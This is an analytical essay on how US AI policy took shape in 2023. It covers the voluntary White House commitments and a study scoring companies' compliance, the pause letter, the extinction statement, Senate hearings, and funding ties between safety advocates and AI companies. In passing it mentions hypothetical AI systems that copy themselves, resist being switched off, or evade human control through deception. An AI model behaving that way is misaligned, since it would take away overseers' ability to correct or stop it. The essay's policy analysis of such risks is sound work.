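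The change mattered because most of the eight companies were not building models to rival GPT-4, so many of the promises might never have applied to them under the July wording. The September wording could cover even a fairly modest model if it was the company's best so far. The commitments therefore extended to more companies but were less specific to frontier AI.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

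The most detailed test of compliance is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported its safety evaluations. They answered these for 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

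A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (about 76%), and the full group discussed the rest. The two researchers disagreed partly because the commitments were vague, since nobody had defined what it meant to empower a safety team or protect children.

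OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with less than 45% for the eight that joined in September.

Scores on individual promises varied just as widely:

- **Watermarking.** The average was 92.2%, but companies that made no image or sound models received full marks automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 83.9%.
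- **Rewards for reporting flaws.** The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.
- **Sharing information with the government.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.
- **Testing for every listed risk.** Again, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the first figure fits their other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could be at most 20.8%.

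Most of the companies may have protected their weights despite this low score, since they had strong commercial reasons to do so. Describing defences in detail may help an attacker, and the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence for most of the promises.

High scores are also difficult to interpret. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know about their products. The companies might have published the same information without making any commitments. To find out whether the commitments changed their behaviour, one would need to compare their practices before and after July 2023, and preferably with those of similar companies that had not signed. The study makes no such comparison, so it can't measure the effect of the commitments.

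Compliance is weak evidence of why the companies signed. A company might keep a promise because its leaders fear dangerous models, because customers expect it, or because it hopes to avoid a stricter law, and its compliance score would be the same in each case. A company that broke a promise may still have been sincere in 2023, because its leaders, finances or competitors may have changed since then.

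Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments fitted their existing practices better. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that these companies helped write the commitments. But the White House had invited the leaders of the field, and large companies can afford more safety staff and more public documentation, which could also explain the scores. Not every early signatory scored well, either. Inflection, one of the first seven, scored only 36.7%.

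### Were closed negotiations justified?

Critics objected both to the commitments and to how the White House had reached them. Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the White House had deliberated with companies behind closed doors. She wanted a wider public debate that would raise issues on which companies were unlikely to make voluntary commitments, because those issues threatened their business models. James Steyer of Common Sense Media doubted that technology companies would live up to a voluntary pledge. Other advocacy groups welcomed the commitments but pressed Congress and regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails", according to Common Dreams.

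Kak's complaint helps to explain some of what the commitments left out. The companies did not promise to disclose all their training data, compensate people harmed by their models, or stop work if a test went badly, and a process that depended on their consent was unlikely to produce such promises. The White House also heard from people outside the companies. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders the week before the announcement, but by then there was little time to change the text.

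Officials replied that they had limited power. Buchanan told a Washington think tank in December 2024 that the government had "very little control over what companies put out", according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). On the day of the announcement, Zients told Axios that Congress would have to pass a law to give officials authority over the industry and make the promises last.

In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) conceded that the commitments were easy to criticise as too weak, too vague and too late. She defended them by contrasting the United States with Europe, where legislators were close to passing a comprehensive AI law. The commitments look thin next to that law, but the realistic alternative in July 2023 was probably no agreement at all, at least until the executive order three months later.

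This reply justifies the voluntary form better than the secrecy. Officials could have published a draft and invited comments without an act of Congress. That spring, the Commerce Department had asked for public comments on how audits could make AI systems trustworthy. Comments would have taken time, and a public argument might have driven away one of the seven companies. Zients told Axios that the lesson of social media was to "move fast". Officials seem to have preferred a quick agreement that every company would accept to a stronger one that some might refuse.

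## What did the extinction statement and outside advocates change?

Safety advocates had no known part in writing the July commitments. They did most of their work that spring in public. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to warn people about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement four weeks later. Some advocates later met officials or testified in the Senate. Their requests and the officials' replies are dated, so readers can check what the government did after hearing from them.

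### The pause letter

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to pause for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The best-known signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. About 1,000 people had signed when the letter became news, and Marcus told the Senate in May that the number had reached about 27,000. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, pointed out that few signatories worked at the leading AI companies.

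The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. On 30 March the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said it had come out the day before, according to the White House transcript. The Commerce Department asked for comments on AI audits only 13 days after the letter's release, and Schumer announced his outline for legislation 15 days after it. The letter is therefore even less likely to have prompted either of them than its printed date suggests.

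At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with several of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the government a single approach to AI risks. She used that phrase five times in a few minutes and did not mention a pause. The reporter then quoted a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, who had warned that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked the reporter for the drama.

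Her answer counts against the idea that the letter started federal work on AI. Press secretaries often say that the government is already dealing with a problem, so her word alone is weak evidence, but Biden did discuss AI with his science advisers five days later. When a reporter asked him that day whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address*). Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’* reported that the National Security Council made no comment on the moratorium for more than 24 hours.

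At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of the risks of generative AI: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour, manipulation of their opinions, and damage to elections. He then asked the witnesses whether the letter's signatories were right to want a six-month moratorium. None of his five risks involved extinction or loss of control, so he seems to have used the letter to press worries he already had.

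The witnesses offered little support for the proposed pause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and he cared more about delaying releases to 100 million people than about delaying training. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. OpenAI therefore expected to do roughly what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons and without promising to. Hawley asked Montgomery whether a pause would help companies develop safety standards. She doubted that it was practical, and he moved on to his own idea, letting people sue.

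A document's inclusion in the official record of the hearing shows that a group sent it to the subcommittee, but not that any senator read it. The Future of Life Institute's memorandum, written the day before the hearing, takes up about three pages of the record, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy takes up more than 1,200. One of the ten submissions is dated six days after the hearing.

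Hawley's question is slightly stronger evidence, because it shows that the letter had reached him. To show that the letter changed a decision, we would need to find something he did because of it. The most likely place to find that is his list of five principles for AI legislation, published on 7 June. They covered lawsuits, personal data, children, China and licensing, but not a pause.

Marc Rotenberg, who supported the pause, leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy. On 30 March the center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt new commercial releases of its models. This request was narrower than the pause, and the commission already had the power to grant it. By July the commission was investigating OpenAI, though its questions mainly concerned false statements about real people and the security of personal data. It did not halt any releases. The complaint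 may have prompted the investigation, or the commission may have had its own reasons.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. He told the newspaper he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

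Hinton's warning made the advocates' fears more credible, partly because it went against his own interests. He gave up his job and said that part of him regretted his life's work. But he did not bring the government a plan, and he rejected the advocates' main proposal, a pause. He had not signed the pause letter, and a few days after his resignation became public he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He wanted people to put far more resources into working out how to keep AI under control.

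News of Hinton's resignation came three days before Harris met the four chief executives. The White House probably did not arrange that meeting in three days, so Hinton probably did not cause it. His resignation mattered more at the end of the month, when he became the most prominent scientist to sign the extinction statement.

### The extinction statement

The 22-word statement does not ask any government to adopt a particular policy. MeriTalk reported that the Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. People have common knowledge when they agree, know that others agree, and know that the others know it too. An official who privately worried about extinction might now raise the subject without fearing that colleagues would find it strange.

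More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by 30 May. Because it included no remedy, people could sign it while disagreeing about what to do. The signatories included Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, Altman, who had criticised it, and Hinton, who had called a pause unrealistic. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, whereas the Future of Life Institute had briefly listed people who had not signed its pause letter, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

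When reporters asked about the statement, Jean-Pierre responded in general terms and would not say whether Biden believed that mismanaged AI could lead to extinction, according to a political newsletter, *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (2023). The White House therefore did not publicly endorse the one claim the signatories had made. Her caution is not evidence that officials ignored the statement, though, because a yes from a press secretary would have made headlines around the world.

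In April Jen Easterly, who led the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had already compared AI with nuclear weapons and called it the biggest issue of the century. She added that the country lacked the legal and regulatory systems to handle it safely. In the Senate on 16 May, Senator Kennedy asked witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He was partly joking, but Altman answered him with his licensing plan.

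One member of Congress, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu of California, signed the statement. Three weeks later he introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI, but he had already proposed both a commission and a federal AI agency in a newspaper article in January. His signature is better evidence that he agreed with the advocates than that they had persuaded him.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was much more willing to discuss extinction. He acknowledged that reports of existential risks would worry people and assured them that his government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June, eight days after the statement, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He then met Biden in Washington, where AI was a large part of their conversations, according to CBS coverage collected by the White House.

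The statement might therefore have affected American policy through Britain by strengthening the case for the summit, which later gave Biden a deadline for signing his order. But it did not introduce Sunak to the idea of existential risk. He had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, six days before the statement, and the government's account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

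### Who met the officials?

Advocates can also influence policy by talking to officials directly, and lists of participants show which groups had access. The lists need a clear counting rule, because journalists described the same people in very different ways. Before and after Biden's meeting in San Francisco on 20 June, the Associated Press called his guests technology leaders, and UPI called them industry executives. De Vynck and Lima described them in *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI* as civil society leaders who had criticised large technology companies.

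The count below uses each person's job and public record on the day of the event:

- An executive worked for a company that built or sold AI.
- A safety advocate worked outside those companies and had already called publicly for action on severe risks from advanced AI.
- Other guests count as civil society if they represented an organisation, and as academics if they came from a university.

| Event in 2023 | Executives | Safety advocates | Other civil society | Other academics |
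|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's meeting, 20 June (six of eight guests) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Harris's meeting, mid-July | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Senate hearing, 25 July | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Associated Press counted eight guests at Biden's meeting, and the White House's collection of news stories lists six. Buolamwini led an advocacy group concerned mainly with biased algorithms, and Steyer led one concerned mainly with children. Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich were from Stanford University, and Jennifer Doudna, a chemist, was from the University of California, Berkeley. The sixth was Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for its criticism of social media.

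Tristan Harris is the hardest person to classify. He counts as a safety advocate because he signed the pause letter and told an audience that March that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. But in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, he said he had focused on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden, giving as examples a fake video of the president and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. When the interviewer asked whether he shared the researchers' fear of extinction, he said the stakes were very high but did not answer directly. If people were classified by what they raised at the meeting, Harris would count as other civil society, and Biden's meeting would have had no safety advocates.

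He also said that the guests had not focused on specific regulations. He had discussed those separately with White House science staff and others, including the idea that making companies liable for harm would slow the race to release new models. Guest lists are therefore limited evidence of who discussed policy, since by his account the meeting that made the news involved little of that discussion, and nobody published a list of who took part in the separate talks.

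Vice President Harris met ten leaders in July, including the heads of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and AARP, which represents older people. The leaders described scams aimed at older people, women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated systems were tracking them, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*. No organisation devoted mainly to severe risks attended. The nearest was Encode Justice, a youth group led by Sneha Revanur. Later that year, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute jointly rejected what they called a false choice between addressing present harms and potential catastrophes. But in July the group was better known for campaigning against biased algorithms, so Revanur counts here as other civil society.

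Only one of the 16 guests whose names are known from the two White House meetings was a safety advocate. The administration consulted people outside the industry, but mostly those worried about harms AI was already causing. If safety advocates influenced the executive order's provisions on frontier models, they probably didn't do so through these meetings.

### The Senate hearing on 25 July

The advocates' visible access was far better in the Senate. Amodei, Bengio and Russell were the witnesses at Blumenthal and Hawley's second hearing on AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. All three had signed the extinction statement, and Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter.

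In May, Altman noted that most of the discussion was about current risks, and Marcus complained that the participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". The July witnesses discussed long-term risk at length. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In written testimony published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell said he had spent a decade studying how people can keep power over machines that will become more powerful than people. He wanted regulators to require a kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers.

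Observers noticed the change. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction, began as an attempt to write down a handful of quotations on the subject, but its author was surprised to find so many. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks". Both accounts focus on passages that interested their writers, and the Center acknowledged that participants also discussed privacy, misinformation and jobs.

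Blumenthal had come to support an agency more firmly. In May he had said only that the slow pace of Congress might be a reason to create one, and had warned that it would fail without enough money and scientific expertise. In July he said, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency" (Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). He wanted it to fund research into defences against AI systems that nobody could control, such as one that resisted being switched off. He had not mentioned that danger in his opening statement ten weeks earlier.

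This is the best evidence that a senator's view moved towards the advocates', though several things could have moved it. The extinction statement, the companies' July commitments and more private conversations all came between the two hearings, and both Marcus and Altman had already argued for an agency in May. The choice of witnesses also explains much of the difference between the hearings, since Bengio and Russell could be expected to talk about loss of control. Their invitations may be partly an effect of the statement, which had made both men more prominent. But Blumenthal had already promised in May to invite academics, and Russell was already well known as a co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

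Blumenthal already wanted to act quickly, and the advocates' warnings gave him another reason. In his remarks, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he says Congress must not repeat its mistake with social media, "which was to delay and disregard the danger". He had said much the same in May about misinformation and lost jobs.

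The change in Blumenthal's language had only a modest effect on the framework he and Hawley published in September. Licensing for sophisticated models could have covered the dangers Bengio and Russell described, but none of the framework's five headings dealt specifically with loss of control.

The Future of Life Institute had also changed its request by then. On the day of the hearing, it issued a statement applauding the committee and offering five principles for oversight (Aguirre, 2023, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*). It still wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, but that is a much milder demand than an immediate halt. This fits Kingdon's account of how people soften their proposals.

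### The Insight Forums

Schumer's forums brought in many more people. Roughly half of the guests at the first one, on 13 September, were current or former technology executives, including Musk, who had signed the pause letter but counts as an executive because he was running xAI. Most of the others represented unions, civil rights groups or the entertainment industry. Among them were Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had both attended Vice President Harris's meeting in July. Tristan Harris, who also attended the forum, was the clearest example of a safety advocate.

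The advocates became more prominent as the series of forums went on. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the second forum, on 24 October. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he thanked senators for their diligence in addressing a "critical issue". The subject that day was innovation, so his audience was not limited to senators who had chosen to hear about catastrophe. Bengio and Russell attended Schumer's 6 December forum on guarding against "doomsday scenarios", alongside others who thought the danger exaggerated.

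These dates limit what the forums could have changed in 2023. Tegmark spoke six days before Biden signed the executive order, when Biden's staff had almost finished it, and the doomsday forum came five weeks after the signing. Any effect would therefore have been on Congress. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums, but it left committees to write the laws, and its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development.

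### Did warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Days after the pause letter was published, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it distracted people from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. If these critics were right, the advocates could have made policy worse by drawing attention away from the people Vice President Harris met in July.

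Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different kinds of risk.

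In a large experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because the sample was large and the experimental design lets the researchers attribute the differences to the headlines, this is good evidence that people can become more worried about one AI risk without becoming less worried about another.

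The survey experiments are weaker evidence about Washington. A participant can be very worried about ten things at once, but senators and presidents have limited time for hearings and other work. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas officials heard these warnings for months. The warnings could have taken committee time away from other issues even if they made no one less worried about those issues.

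Officials' actions in 2023 provide few signs that talk of extinction distracted them from present harms. At the July hearing, Blumenthal also asked about "immediate threats to the integrity of our elections system", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by his office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's contents page for the hearing lists only one document added to the record, an article Hawley submitted about the toll on workers who clean up ChatGPT's output. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models. Two days after he signed it, Vice President Harris applied the advocates' word "existential" to present harms, arguing in London that a faulty algorithm that deprives an older man of his health care is existential for him. She and others might still have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned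 extinction.

### A refused request and a late statement

The main argument for the advocates' influence is that they made severe risk a respectable subject. In March, a roomful of journalists laughed at a quotation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In December, the institute's head, Malo Bourgon, gave a written statement to the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. Between those events, Blumenthal began to talk about machines that resist being switched off, and Biden signed an order that defined dual-use foundation models to include those that could evade human control through deception. The order does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", but officials who found the whole subject absurd probably would not have written that definition.

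The extinction statement came out after the White House had met the chief executives and the Senate had begun its hearings, so it cannot be why either started paying attention to AI. It came early enough to affect the content of the July commitments and the executive order, but officials could have learned about loss of control from the companies alone, since Altman had already told senators about tests for self-copying. The statement was also respected in good part because executives had signed it, so it is difficult to separate the advocates' influence from theirs.

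The refusal of the pause is weaker evidence against the advocates' influence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute did not get what it most wanted, and even some of its allies thought the idea unrealistic, but a group can lose on its main request and still win on smaller ones. An extreme proposal can also make a milder one look moderate. At the May hearing, Altman rejected a pause and immediately proposed audits and safety standards instead. He might have sounded more radical if nobody had been asking for a complete halt, though there is no direct evidence that any senator reasoned this way.

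The advocates' strongest claim to have shaped the order's content rests on their smaller requests, especially the letter's call to track large pools of computing power. The institute expanded on this call in April 2023 in *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended regulating access to computing power, among other measures. Six months later, Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters. Neither the July commitments nor the export controls had included such reporting by American developers.

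Even so, the letter contains only a phrase about tracking, with no threshold or legal authority for the government to use. Tegmark and his fellow signatories may have helped spread the idea, but the people who turned it into the order's reporting rule were more likely specialists in Washington, some of whom had ties to both the advocates and the companies.

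## Were the executives and the advocates separate causes?

Washington's policy specialists had ties to both the advocates and the companies, and those two groups also had ties to each other. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, OpenAI and Anthropic both grew partly out of fears about advanced AI, and one foundation had funded both OpenAI and the group that published the statement. If the executives and the advocates were one group, it would make little sense to ask which of them moved Washington. But they disagreed on important points, most obviously the pause.

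### Altman's proposal of 2015

In early 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He made the remark about the greatest threat to humanity, which Blumenthal quoted to him eight years later, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, probably without hating them, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that many safety advocates also admired.

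In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the US government to regulate the development of machine intelligence through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to explain how they worked. Beyond a certain point, the government might require them to use computers cut off from any network and to let outsiders review parts of their code. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the proposal on 6 March, about nine months before OpenAI's launch. Altman had publicly supported a new agency eight years before Senator Graham asked him about one.

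Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts. They included Dario Amodei, whom he singled out, and two safety advocates, Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky. Muehlhauser was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance. The thanks show that safety advocates had a chance to influence Altman's first proposal for regulation, but not what, if anything, they changed. Comparing the drafts with the published posts would show that, if Altman kept the drafts.

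### Money, board seats and families

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), its staff wanted a close relationship with a company at the forefront of AI because they expected such companies to be essential for making work on AI risk more respectable, and for shaping policy discussions if very powerful AI seemed close. Karnofsky would help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, visit about once a week, and encourage the company to analyse future policy problems in depth.

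This is the best evidence that advocates intended to influence policy through a company. Open Philanthropy published it six years before the events of 2023, so nobody wrote it to claim credit for them. But it doesn't show that the advocates succeeded in influencing the company. In a later discussion on a forum for effective altruists, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter pointed out that it is "pretty tough" to establish what difference any board member made. Karnofsky also held the seat for only a few years.

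Influence could also run from companies to advocates. OpenAI made the first approach, asking Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money. He called the deal "mutual validation", in which each side benefited from the other's reputation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

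By 2023 the executives and the advocates had more ties to each other. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to build a company more focused on safety. In October 2023, Politico described many of these ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Person or group | Tie to safety advocates | Tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
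| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder of Open Philanthropy, with his wife | Took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy | Married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and a former roommate of her brother Dario |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior officer for AI policy at Open Philanthropy | One of Anthropic's four board members |
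| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research organisation that received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 | Joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic in September 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 | Published a statement that three AI chief executives signed |

Because of these ties, any count of executives and advocates depends on how people with links to both groups are classified. If Muehlhauser had met a senator in 2023, the meeting could have counted as access for Anthropic or for Open Philanthropy. The ties were also much stronger at some companies than at others. Politico reported none between Open Philanthropy and the leaders of Microsoft or Google, who attended the same White House meeting as Altman and Amodei.

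### The dispute over congressional fellows

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Schumer's three main colleagues on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton, a congressional watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because people with financial links to AI companies might be helping to write those companies' rules.

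Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said that many of the groups it funded did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated any of them. Horizon's director said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a document from August 2022 inviting candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

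The fellows had access, but Politico did not show that any of them had written a particular provision. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on licensing, and insisted that Blumenthal made his own decisions. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, treated the programme as another way for Silicon Valley to influence government from the inside. She also reported that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The comparison is rough because the lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, but the companies could afford to spend far more on influence.

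An email in the same article is more useful for tracing the idea of licensing. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, sent several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND confirmed the email's contents. Alstott sent the email 27 days before Altman testified, so at least some congressional staff had probably read a licensing proposal before Altman proposed licensing to Congress.

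The email weakens the case that Altman brought licensing to Congress. His support could still have been decisive, because nobody knows whether Blumenthal's or Hawley's staff read Alstott's document. A proposal that a researcher had asked people to keep off the internet also could not reassure senators the way a chief executive's public endorsement could. The senators may have needed both a detailed plan and a company willing to accept it.

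### Where the two groups disagreed

When OpenAI began, its founders wanted to spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolise it. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people worried about AI risk, objected that this made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If AI went quickly from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's, sharing it widely could be disastrous. Open Philanthropy had similar doubts, but by 2017 its staff were no longer aware of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had published material that allowed for keeping some discoveries secret. OpenAI seems to have moved towards the advocates on this point, but it is unknown whether they persuaded it.

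By 2023 the main disagreement was about pace. The pause letter would have let developers keep training models up to the level of GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop advancing while its rivals caught up. The extinction statement did not ask for a pause. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who thought this omission suited OpenAI because a pause would have threatened its lead. But the omission also made the statement easier to sign, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's interests determined the wording.

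The companies had a lot to lose from a long halt. By October 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year, about 30% higher than in the summer, according to Lazzaro. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon was expected to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic. Executives could sincerely fear advanced AI and still have strong reasons to keep building it. Most advocates had no such reasons, and many doubted that a company racing its rivals could be careful enough.

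Some people on the safety side also had commercial interests in AI, so those interests did not fully separate the advocates from the executives. Government Technology (2023) noted reports that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT after signing the pause letter. Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, although he promised to give any profits to his philanthropic work. Safety advocates also disagreed about whether to work with the companies or campaign against them.

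### Three ways the groups could have been connected

Advocates may have acted through executives, by convincing them that advanced AI was dangerous, and the executives may then have convinced officials. Alternatively, both groups may have gone to Washington at about the same time because each was reacting independently to new models. Or each group may have made the other more credible, with the executives' knowledge making the advocates sound less eccentric and the advocates' independence making the executives sound less self-serving.

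More than one of these patterns could be true, but they predict different evidence.

| Pattern | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates acted through executives | Notes or drafts in which an executive adopts an advocate's idea and later takes it to officials | Signs that the executive held the idea before any contact with advocates |
| Both responded to new models | Both become active soon after a release, without coordinating | Long campaigns with the same intensity before and after the release |
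| Each made the other more credible | Officials respond more to a joint warning than to the same warning from one group | Officials respond in the same way whoever signs |

The self-copying test that Altman proposed to senators is the clearest sign that ideas passed from advocates to officials through a company. The Alignment Research Center had already run such a test on GPT-4. In 2017 its founder, Paul Christiano, was both a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a researcher at OpenAI. Because he had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, even this idea may not have started outside the companies.

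New models explain the timing better. Altman asked for an agency in 2015, with advocates reading his drafts, but Congress neither created one nor seriously considered it. He asked again in 2023, and four months later two senators presented a plan with licensing at the top. Much had changed by then, including how famous Altman was, but his fame came largely from ChatGPT. The comparison suggests that neither group could have achieved much in 2015, when most politicians had never used an impressive AI system. It does not show whether either group was needed once ChatGPT existed.

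The extinction statement fits the third pattern. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times article, opened with a group of industry leaders warning about technology they were building themselves. A small non-profit would probably not have received the same coverage on its own. The executives also benefited from having independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio sign with them.

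It is less clear that the executives' names changed how officials responded. The White House press secretary endorsed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, though the two are hard to compare because only the letter called for a pause. A better test would be to show congressional staff the same warning, randomly varying whether the signatories are executives, independent scientists or both. This could measure the signatories' credibility, but it could not recreate the politics of 2023.

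### A worked example

Suppose the outcome is a binding federal rule on frontier AI by the end of 2023. The probabilities below are invented, only to show how the connection between the two groups affects the answer.

| Who presses for action | Chance of action |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 0.2 |
| Executives only | 0.7 |
| Advocates only | 0.6 |
| Both groups | 0.8 |

If both groups press for action, the chance of federal action is 0.8. Without the executives it falls to 0.6, and without the advocates it falls to 0.7. Without either group it falls to 0.2. That loss of 0.6 is twice the sum of the separate losses, 0.2 and 0.1, so the separate losses understate how much the two groups mattered together. The groups are partly redundant causes, because each can produce much of the effect when the other is absent.

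Shapley values are one way to divide the 0.6 between the executives and the advocates. Each group's share is the average of what it would add if it came first and what it would add if it came second.

| Order of arrival | Executives add | Advocates add |
|---|---|---|
| Executives first | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| Advocates first | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

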